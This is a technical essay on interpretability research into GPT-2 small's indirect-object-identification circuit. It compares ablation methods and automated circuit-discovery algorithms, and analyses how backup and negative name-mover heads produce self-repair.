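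A constant cannot tell the circuit that the answer is Mary. That information has to come through the edges the circuit keeps. But a constant can act as a switch. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ always have the same value, +1 or −1, and a third component $C$ is 0 on every prompt. The model's output is

$$Y = A + C \cdot B$$

The full model uses only $A$, because $C$ keeps $B$ switched off. Suppose a circuit keeps $B$ and ablates $A$ and $C$. Mean ablation sets both to 0, so the output is always 0 and the squared loss is 1, which correctly shows that the circuit is missing something. Optimal ablation sets $A$ to 0 and $C$ to 1. The output then equals $B$ and the loss is 0, so the circuit looks perfect although the full model never uses $B$.

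This example also weakens the claim that any loss above the optimal level comes from spoofing. Mean ablation inserts a neutral value for $A$ and the true value for $C$, so its loss of 1 comes entirely from deletion. Optimal ablation avoids that loss only by turning on an unused route.

Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms that the model did not use before. They think this is unlikely for a sufficiently complex task, because a model would waste capacity by maintaining many dormant mechanisms. This argument is less convincing for IOI, where GPT-2 small has at least some redundancy. Some of its backup name movers contribute little until the main ones fail.

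They also ran a control with random circuits of 400 to 500 edges. To save time, they fitted the constants for 200 batches of prompts instead of the usual 10,000.

| Ablation | Loss of random circuits | Loss of the optimised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |

The constants lower the loss of random circuits by 36% compared with counterfactual ablation. That loss is still far higher than the optimised circuit's, and further fitting made little difference in a smaller test. Li and Janson conclude that optimal ablation reveals specialised components and does not create the behaviour from unrelated ones.

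The control rules out the crudest version of the objection, that the constants could make almost any circuit do IOI. The random circuits' loss of 2.7 is far above the roughly 0.29 that a model would incur just from being unable to choose between the names, so they must also fail to predict plausible words. The control is less informative about dormant routes, because a random set of edges is unlikely to include a complete backup route from the names to the output, but a search could find one.

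In the error test by Zhang and colleagues, the manual circuit reproduced even fewer of GPT-2 small's mistakes with optimal constants than with ABC means, which is some further reason for caution. But those mistakes are too rare to affect the average loss much, so preserving them would have done little to improve the fit.

### What a benchmark found

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared optimal, mean and counterfactual ablation values within one search method, edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. They ranked the edges with each kind of value, then built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them.

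For each circuit $C$, they measured how much of the full model's logit difference it recovers, on a scale where 0 is a model with everything ablated ($\varnothing$) and 1 is the full model ($N$):

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. The final score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across all circuit sizes, so lower is better. They also trained a separate model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance, and tested how well each ranking put that circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this test, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

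| Search | Values used in the search | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Ranking of true edges in the trained model (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching | Optimal | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | None | 0.75 | 0.44 |

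In GPT-2 small, optimal constants did no better than means, and counterfactual values did far better than both. However, Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, whichever values the search had used, and they say this favours the counterfactual search. They also fitted the optimal constants before the search, to predict the right answers, whereas Li and Janson fit theirs together with the circuit, to match the full model's output. The benchmark therefore shows that optimal constants do not improve edge attribution patching on this test, but it does not test Li and Janson's joint method.

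The tie between edge attribution patching and uniform gradient sampling is also weak evidence that they perform equally well on small circuits. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range that the score averages over. A 1,000-edge circuit has about 3% of the edges, so an advantage at that size would barely change the score.

The gap between counterfactual and optimal values is large in GPT-2 small but much smaller in Qwen-2.5, a newer model with half a billion parameters. There, the distances on IOI were 0.15 for counterfactual values, 0.16 for optimal values and 0.18 for means. In the model with the specified circuit, where the score depends on the true edges and not on any ablation, counterfactual values do slightly worse than the other two. Much of the advantage of counterfactual values in GPT-2 small may therefore come from using the same ablation for the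 search and the test.

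## Which of the listed heads do automated searches recover?

The better automated searches find the name movers and S-inhibition heads. They find the heads that detect the repeated name less consistently, and some cannot find the negative name movers at any setting. The results also depend on which version of the circuit researchers compare the searches with, which has variously been all 26 heads, a selection of 15, and a graph of about 1,000 edges.

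### How ACDC works

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the full graph of GPT-2 small, which they count as 32,923 edges. It needs a set of IOI prompts, an ABC prompt to go with each, and a threshold $\tau$. The search then runs backwards through the model:

1. Start at the output and take the edges that enter it one at a time, usually from the latest layer to the earliest.
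2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the ABC prompt, and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output.
3. If cutting the edge has raised the divergence by less than $\tau$, leave it cut for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Once every edge into the output has had its turn, move to the component before it and do the same, until the search reaches the input.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the circuit so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ for that circuit without the edge, ACDC cuts the edge if

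$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Each test therefore runs on a model that has already lost some edges. If two heads do the same job, cutting the first changes little, but the second then becomes essential. The order of testing determines which head stays in the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues found that this order sometimes affects the results.

The threshold limits how much each cut can add to the divergence, but not the total. Two hundred cuts that each add 0.005 would bring the divergence to 1, even though each increase is far below a threshold of 0.0575.

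### Nine heads out of 26

Conmy and colleagues used that threshold for the IOI circuit they display. They ran the search on 50 sentences from a single template and treated each head as one node, without separating its queries, keys and values. The search took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all of them from the manual circuit.

The search found nine heads, all of them on the manual list of 26, and missed the other 17. Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would all be on the list about once in 18 million draws, so the agreement is almost certainly not due to chance.

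In the paper's text, Conmy and colleagues describe the nine heads by class, not by number. They list name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads in one passage, but write in another that the circuit has no previous token heads. The second passage is probably right, since it goes on to describe a run with a lower threshold that does find them.

That run used a threshold of 0.00398 and kept 443 edges, 1.3% of the total. It recovered previous token heads and both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but it also kept several heads that are not on the manual list, including 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call these additional heads extraneous, which may be right, but their absence from the manual list doesn't prove it.

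### Why do the negative heads drop out?

ACDC can also use logit difference in place of KL divergence. It then tries to keep the logit difference high, and cuts an edge if

$$\text{LD}(H) - \text{LD}(H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$$

A negative name mover lowers the logit difference, so cutting its edge to the output raises the difference. If it goes from 3.0 to 3.5, the left-hand side is −0.5, which is below any positive threshold. The search therefore always cuts the edge, because its objective rewards better performance and the head makes performance worse. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads this way.

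KL divergence does penalise the loss of a negative head, but moderate changes in a logit have small effects on it. If the IO name starts at its average probability of 0.49, and cutting an edge raises its logit by $\delta$ and affects no other logit, the divergence goes from zero to

$$\ln(0.51 + 0.49\,e^{\delta}) - 0.49\,\delta$$

By this rough calculation, an edge is kept at a threshold of 0.0575 only if cutting it shifts the logit by about 0.7, while a shift of 0.18 is enough at 0.00398. The same requirement applies to helpful heads with modest effects, which may be why so many of them are also missing from the nine-head circuit.

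Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules that should keep negative heads in the circuit. With the first, ACDC matches the circuit's logit difference to the full model's instead of maximising it. This was unstable, and in one run of an early version the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. The same edge can be kept or removed depending on whether the circuit's logit difference is currently above or below the full model's. The second rule keeps any edge that changes the logit difference much in either direction, and it recovered the manual circuit even less well than maximising did.

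Maximising also produced some circuits with logit differences above 15, about four times the full model's. These circuits do the task far more decisively than GPT-2 small does, so they describe the model poorly.

### What happens with another metric or ablation?

To compare recovery across all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues measured the share of the manual circuit's edges and the share of all other edges that the search kept at each threshold. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve. The area under it is 1 if the search separates the manual circuit's edges perfectly from the rest, and about 0.5 if it picks edges at random.

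They ran the same test on adapted versions of two older pruning methods. Subnetwork probing gives every component a mask between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal output with the replacement. It trains all the masks together to keep the circuit accurate and small. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

| Replacement and metric | ACDC, edges | Subnetwork probing, edges | Head importance, edges | ACDC, nodes | Subnetwork probing, nodes | Head importance, nodes |
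|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC prompt, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| ABC prompt, logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Zero, KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| Zero, logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.728 |

Of the three methods, ACDC is the best at recovering edges when the metric is KL divergence and the worst when it is logit difference. Switching to logit difference hurts its recovery of nodes less, so it still finds many of the right components but is less successful at finding the connections between them. With zero ablation, ACDC does no better than guessing, or slightly worse, partly because the reference circuit is based on ablation with ABC prompts rather than zeros.

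Head importance scoring looks almost immune to the choice of ablation, but I would not be the only reader to find that too good to be true:

 across all the tasks in the study, seven of its eight edge scores are identical to three decimal places under the two ablations. Different replacement values should give different estimates, so the zero setting may not have taken effect in those runs.

### Estimating every edge at once

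ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together from gradients. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

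Here $x_u$ is the sender's output on the original prompt, $x_u'$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient measures how sensitive the metric $\mathcal{L}$ is to small changes in $v$'s input. The product estimates the effect on the metric of swapping one output for the other, assuming the metric responds linearly.

That assumption can fail badly. In the earlier example of a partially cut edge, the loss is $0.3 + 0.2(1-\alpha)^2$. Its slope at $\alpha = 1$ is zero, so EAP would score the edge as useless.

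The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG), from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and original values. With five points (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the estimate in this example is 0.16, much closer to the true effect of 0.2. Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path between the two values with one that adapts to the model, and takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

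Unlike ACDC, these methods don't update their scores as edges are removed. Edge pruning avoids this problem by training masks on all the edges together, much as uniform gradient sampling does.

### Six algorithms and 15 heads

Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT, a software library that runs many search methods in the same format. They tried six of them on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 256 prompts for the search and 256 for scoring. The six were ACDC, the three EAP methods, IBCircuit and CD-T. IBCircuit trains masks to preserve the task while letting through as little information as possible. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model.

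They compared each method's 15 highest-scoring nodes with 15 "canonical" heads, not with all 26. Their list of canonical classes leaves out the negative name movers. The written results give totals and classes, from which we can work out how many heads each method found:

| Method | Canonical heads recovered | Canonical heads missed | Other nodes in the top 15 | Patching score | Zero-ablation score |
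|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 6 | 6, including MLP 0 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 6 | 6, including MLP 0 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 5 | 5, including MLP 0 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 13 | 13, all heads | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 15 | 12 MLPs and 3 heads | 0.894 | 1.000 |

(Both scores are 1 when the circuit matches the full model's logit difference. The patching score uses values from corrupted prompts outside the circuit, and the other score uses zeros.)

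Of the canonical heads, the EAP methods recovered mainly name movers and S-inhibition heads. EAP-GP recovered the most, but its circuit performed much worse under zero ablation than the other two methods' circuits.

ACDC's result appears to contradict the original study, in which every head ACDC kept was on the manual list. Seth and colleagues attribute the difference to their own set-up, which forces ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of nodes. They report that the selection includes every head in layer 10, which would be odd if heads were selected only for their importance.

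The number of matches also depends on the reference list. A full row in layer 10 would include heads 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.10, which are all in the 26-head manual circuit. ACDC would therefore have at least six matches against that list instead of two. Some of the EAP methods' "other" heads could also be in the manual circuit.

CD-T is the most surprising case because it scores highly but has no canonical heads among its top 15 nodes. Seth and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be faithful without resembling the known one. But the scores seem to describe a different set of nodes from the top 15, since the same sparsity setting kept 70% of the nodes in another of their experiments. In GPT-2 small that would be about 109 of 156 nodes, at least 97 of them heads. The circuit that scored 1.000 may well contain most of the canonical heads, ranked below the top 15.

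A test on a circuit that large is also easy to pass. In a separate example, an EAP-IG circuit of 46 nodes still scored 0.97 under patching, but only 0.33 under zero ablation.

### Ranking all 144 heads

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison with the full manual list. It ranks every head in the model, leaving MLPs out of this comparison, and tests the EAP methods against a new one, spectral circuit analysis, which uses no corrupted prompts. The new method computes gradients for several paraphrases of each sentence, finds the directions the gradients have in common, and scores each head by its share in those directions.

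With both EAP-IG and the new method, the ten highest-ranked heads were all from the manual circuit. The average positions of two classes were:

| Class | EAP-IG | Spectral circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 6.8 | 5.8 |

These averages limit how low any one head can rank. If positions count from one, the seven positions under spectral circuit analysis add up to 30. Any six of them must add up to at least 21, so all seven heads are in the top nine. The EAP-IG positions add up to 46, so one or two of the heads could rank below ninth.

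The EAP methods do better between positions 15 and 50 of the ranking, where they pick up induction and duplicate token heads that spectral circuit analysis fails to separate from the rest. Their average precision, which would be 1 if all 26 manually identified heads ranked first, is 0.86–0.89, compared with 0.694 for spectral circuit analysis and roughly 0.2 for a random order.

This also makes CircuitKIT's score of nine out of 15 for EAP-IG look less like a failure. When the comparison uses the whole manual list and only ranks heads, nearly all the heads EAP-IG ranks highest are on that list.

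### Letting neurons compete with heads

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, searched over GPT-2 small's 36,864 individual MLP neurons as well as its 144 heads. Their method, S³martCirc, trains three probabilities for each node: that it is unimportant, that it mostly passes information along, and that it transforms information. It alternates between finding important nodes and assigning each of them one of the last two roles.

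They scored a circuit by removing it and measuring how much worse the rest of the model did, so a large drop is good:

| Method | Nodes in the IOI circuit | Change in accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 39 | −70.7% |
| Attribution patching | 48 | −12.7% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 38 | −0.2% |
| Edge pruning, adapted to nodes | 38 | 0.0% |
| Random nodes | 77 | 0.0% |
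| S³martCirc | 76 | −96.0% |

S³martCirc's circuit is nearly twice the size of the one found by activation patching, which probably accounts for some of its lead. But size alone does not explain the result, since removing a similar number of random nodes had no effect.

The result for integrated gradients is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Patching*, where a closely related method ranked ten of the manually identified heads highest. One possible reason is that neurons took places in the circuit that heads would otherwise have filled. The edge pruning result also comes from a version that removes nodes, so it is weak evidence about the original method.

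Zheng and colleagues report the percentage of the manual circuit that each method recovered at circuit sizes from 50 to 200 nodes, but they do not list the heads recovered, missed or added. S³martCirc and activation patching recovered similar shares, and most other methods recovered less. The other methods that train masks did especially badly, even with 200 nodes. The manual circuit's 26 heads would fit easily into a circuit of 50 nodes, although Zheng and colleagues write that the number of candidates makes full recovery impossible.

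The recovery rate is also not an independent check on S³martCirc. The method's training objective combines KL divergence with a reward for the right answer, and the paper's weighting of the two terms for IOI in GPT-2 small was the one that recovered most of the manual circuit in its own tests.

S³martCirc's role labels are coarser than the manual ones. Zheng and colleagues class S-inhibition and previous token heads as passing information along, and name movers and negative name movers as transforming it. The specific heads whose labels they discuss, 8.11 and 10.10, were labelled for a different task, predicting the last letter of an acronym. Earlier researchers had found that each head could play either of two roles in that task, while S³martCirc labelled 8.11 as passing information along and 10.10 as transforming it. Head 10.10 is also a backup name mover in the manual IOI circuit, but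 we can't infer its role in IOI from its label in the acronym task.

### How good a standard is the manual circuit?

All these comparisons treat the manual circuit as the correct answer. In the Bau Lab course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, David Bau calls ACDC's results relatively poor. He values it mainly for the idea that researchers can automate the search for circuits and judge the algorithms against known ones, which he thinks has held up reasonably well. For IOI, though, the known circuit has several weaknesses as a reference.

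Wang and colleagues published a list of heads and a diagram of how the classes connect, but scoring ACDC requires a list of edges. Conmy and colleagues made one by connecting every head in a class to every head in the classes linked to it, then adding all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output. The resulting list has 1,041 edges. Nobody had shown that each of them matters, and a search that correctly leaves out a useless edge gets a lower score for it. Even if all 443 edges of the larger ACDC circuit were on the list, the search would have recovered only 43% of the 1,041.

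This reference graph is not especially faithful either. On Conmy and colleagues' prompts, its logit difference was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, and its KL divergence from the full model was 0.44. They acknowledge that human researchers have probably included unnecessary edges and missed more important ones. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) reports that the published circuits perform close to chance when run in isolation. Such scores depend heavily on the test, as the earlier rescoring experiments showed.

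The manual list does not cover MLPs, but most automated searches include them as candidates. In CircuitKIT's comparison, a search that chooses MLP 0 uses up one of its 15 places on what counts as a miss, although GPT-2 small needs MLP 0 for the task.

ACDC also normally uses KL divergence and single ABC prompts, whereas the list is based on logit difference and ABC means. A search could therefore be correct by its own criterion and still disagree with the list. It might even improve on the list and be scored as wrong. For example, the 63 additions that Zhang and colleagues made to reproduce the model's errors would count as false positives here.

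An automated search can also recover a listed head without showing whether it has the same role as in the manual circuit. The manual circuit assigns each head to a token position, but many automated searches give each head a single score for the whole sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends EAP to score positions separately and reports a better balance between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods.

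A mismatch with the manual list is therefore weak evidence against a search, while a match is more informative, especially when the search relies on different assumptions. For example, spectral circuit analysis ranks the name movers and S-inhibition heads at the top even though it uses neither ablation nor a corrupted prompt.

Some of the connections between heads have similar support. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces which earlier heads contribute most to each input of a later head. On 100 IOI prompts, S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the contributors to the name movers' queries and 10 among the contributors to their keys. Four years earlier, Wang and colleagues had also described S-inhibition heads as acting on the name movers through their queries.

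## Why do the backup and negative heads come and go?

Whether ten of the 26 heads on the manual list are included in the circuit depends on the method. The eight backup name movers qualified only after the three main name movers were knocked out, and some searches leave out the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. The knockout also weakens the negative heads' push against the right answer. Later studies attribute much of this to how these heads respond to the name movers' output.

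### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied 10.7 on web text instead of IOI sentences. They call its main behaviour copy suppression, and illustrate it with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to "love".
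3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights show the same pattern. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when 10.7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Its attention also follows the model's current prediction. When the query contains only the prediction of one token, 10.7 attends most to that token in 95.7% of cases.

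To see how much of the head this covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except the suppression of words that the model was already predicting. They compared the damage with that from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9% with $D$ as the average KL divergence from the full model, but it falls to 45% if $D$ is the absolute change in the model's prediction error.

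Copy suppression is useful because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. In an IOI sentence, the copied word is the right answer, so suppressing it gives the head a negative score.

### Why the negative heads need the name movers

Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" into the residual stream at END, and head 10.7 reads from the stream one layer later. McDougall and colleagues broke down 10.7's preference for attending to the IO name over S1 and found that these two name movers contributed the most to the head's query.

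They then replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from ABC prompts, and the heads' preference for attending to the IO name almost vanished. Attention to the IO name exceeded attention to S1 by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. A head that attends equally to "Mary" and "John" lowers both logits by similar amounts, which barely affects the logit difference.

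This explains why the negative heads weaken, but not why Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 had a positive effect after the knockout. The head would have to push "John" down more than "Mary" to have that effect.

Copy suppression may also help explain why corrupting 9.6 in a normal IOI sentence improved the model's answer in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Corrupting this name mover removes its push towards "Mary", but it also reduces how strongly 10.7 and 11.10 push "Mary" down. If the second effect is larger, the model's answer improves.

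The two negative heads also interact. When 10.7 lowers a word's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress. A study that ablates only 10.7 will underestimate its effect, because 11.10 then suppresses more.

### How much of the backup is copy suppression?

For every head after the name movers, McDougall and colleagues measured the direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers were gone ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A head's share of the compensation is

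$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

By this measure, a negative head that goes from −1.5 to −0.5 compensates as much as a backup head that goes from 0.2 to 1.2. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the total. (The text describes a knockout of all three name movers, but the caption of the plot mentions only those in layer 9, which would leave 10.0 running.)

So well over a third of the apparent backup comes from heads that have stopped doing harm. Most of the rest comes from heads that begin to contribute more towards the IO name, and McDougall and colleagues found that these work differently:

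| | When the name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to "Mary" more | lower its logit |
| Backup heads | attend to "Mary" less | raise its logit |

McDougall and colleagues found evidence for the middle column in the model's weights. They combined each name mover's copying matrix with the attention weights of later heads and tested 141 names. Backup heads tended to attend less to the name that the name mover had copied, while negative heads tended to attend more to it. Removing the name movers thus makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and the negative heads attend less to it, and both changes raise the logit difference.

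It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed from the later heads' queries only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises Mary's logit. Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to some other part of the output. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output matters slightly more than the part that raises the logit, so the three-step account of copy suppression is incomplete for IOI.

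### Self-repair outside IOI

Researchers call this general tendency self-repair. An ablation does less damage than expected because changes in later components offset it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it on a much larger scale and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how every later layer's contribution changed. Often one later attention layer raised the right answer's logit more than before, while late MLPs that normally lowered it did so less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

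These two changes resemble the backup and negative name movers, and McGrath and colleagues distinguish them with a toy model. Let a component's output be $x$, which normally equals $u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is the output of a later component. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first, and $y$ is 0 with or without the first. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, the later component contributes only when the first is disturbed, and $y$ is $u$ with or without the first. Ablating $x$ has no effect on $y$ in either case, although only the second case contains a backup.

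Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, including GPT-2. It was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

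Some of the self-repair came from individual MLP neurons that had been counteracting the head's output and did so less once the head was removed, much as head 10.7 does. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

### The part played by the final normalisation

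Part of the repair comes from a rescaling step rather than from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits.

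If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 20 above the average logit, the head adds 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51, but the 2% rescaling raises it by 0.40, so the logit falls by only 0.11 and most of the head's effect is hidden.

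Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. They had to limit the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They also measured it on ordinary text, using the logit of the correct next token.

Normalisation probably matters less for the logit difference in IOI. The same formula applies, with the logit difference in place of the logit. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, so a 2% change in the scaling adds only about 0.07. A larger change would add more, but rescaling multiplies all contributions by the same positive number, so it cannot turn the effect of head 10.7 from negative to positive.

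The choice of ablation also affects how often the scaling factor shrinks. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined, zero ablation reduced it on every token with a large direct effect, mean ablation on 98.75% of them, and resample ablation on 90.66%.

### Did dropout cause it?

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model with spare components can still perform well when others are switched off.

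In the Hydra study, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair in general. They conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. But they studied whole layers of another model on another task, and dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. Training the same model with and without dropout and comparing the two on IOI would test this directly.

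The closest evidence is about the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2 small. But the Pythia models also use separate matrices to read in tokens and to produce logits, while GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for both, so the comparison can't show whether dropout caused the difference.

If dropout isn't the cause, it is puzzling that a model would use capacity to withstand damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda instead favour the idea that several heads can do the same job and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. In support, they report that the backup name movers also move names in some ordinary text, and that these heads begin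 to do so in IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Previous token and induction heads, however, do not seem to have such replacements.

Copy suppression does not need this kind of explanation, because head 10.7 improves predictions on ordinary text and compensates for missing name movers as a side effect. A study from October 2026 extends this argument to most of the backup heads.

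### Turning the name movers down gradually

A knockout gives only two measurements of a later head, one with the name movers intact and one with them removed. Suppose the head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The head may switch on only when the name movers are gone, or the name movers may normally suppress it in proportion to their strength. Running the name movers at half strength would distinguish these explanations, because the head would contribute about 0.1 under the first and 0.3 under the second.

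Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested intermediate strengths. Most of their study concerns larger models that judge statements true or false, but they also ran the test on IOI in GPT-2 small. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names trade places, so that the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Then they set the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 to a mixture of their values on the two sentences:

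$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a')$$

Here $a$ is the value on the original sentence, $a'$ is the value on its partner, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the name movers work normally. At 0 their output is halfway between its values on the two sentences and favours neither name, and at −1 they write the wrong name at full strength. If a name mover normally favours "Mary" by 2, it favours "Mary" by 1 at a dose of ½ and "John" by 2 at a dose of −1.

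At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference a later head supplied, by replacing its output with its output on the partner sentence. They used 300 pairs of sentences at every dose. Their hypothesis was that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, *own*, is the head's contribution when the name movers favour neither name. The slope, $\gamma$, is the coupling coefficient. If it is negative, the head's contribution rises as the name movers weaken, and Ahmad and colleagues call the head a counterweight. Because the term refers only to the slope, a head can add to the right answer in the intact model and still be a counterweight, provided it would add more without the name movers.

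They predicted a clear slope for heads in layers 10 and 11, which can read the output of 9.6 and 9.9, and none for heads in layer 8 or earlier, which cannot. They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1. For the later heads, the slopes were:

| Head | Class in the manual circuit | Slope $\gamma$ | Standard error | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | yes |
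| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | yes |
| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 | 0.005 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | no clear slope |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | no clear slope |

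Seven of the ten heads follow the line, and all seven are counterweights. (Ahmad and colleagues label 11.6 a backup from the published circuit, but it is not on the manual list, so the count for that list is six of nine.)

With this slope, the contribution of head 10.7 rises by 0.89 logits when the dose drops from 1 to 0, which is a quarter of GPT-2 small's usual logit difference. It rises by 1.77 logits when the dose drops from 1 to −1. The same two changes are 0.13 and 0.25 for head 11.2, and 0.02 and 0.04 for head 10.10.

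None of the earlier heads had a clear slope. The lines also predicted the results at doses of ½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues had kept out of the fit, with a typical error of 0.23 standard errors. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve might have predicted the results just as well.

Head 11.10 initially looked like an exception because its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, instead of following a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 10.7 was interfering, so they repeated the test with 10.7 set to the same doses as the name movers. The response of 11.10 became almost perfectly linear, with a slope of −0.27. McDougall and colleagues had already found that each negative head affects how much there is for the other to suppress.

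### Why a "semblance" of self-repair?

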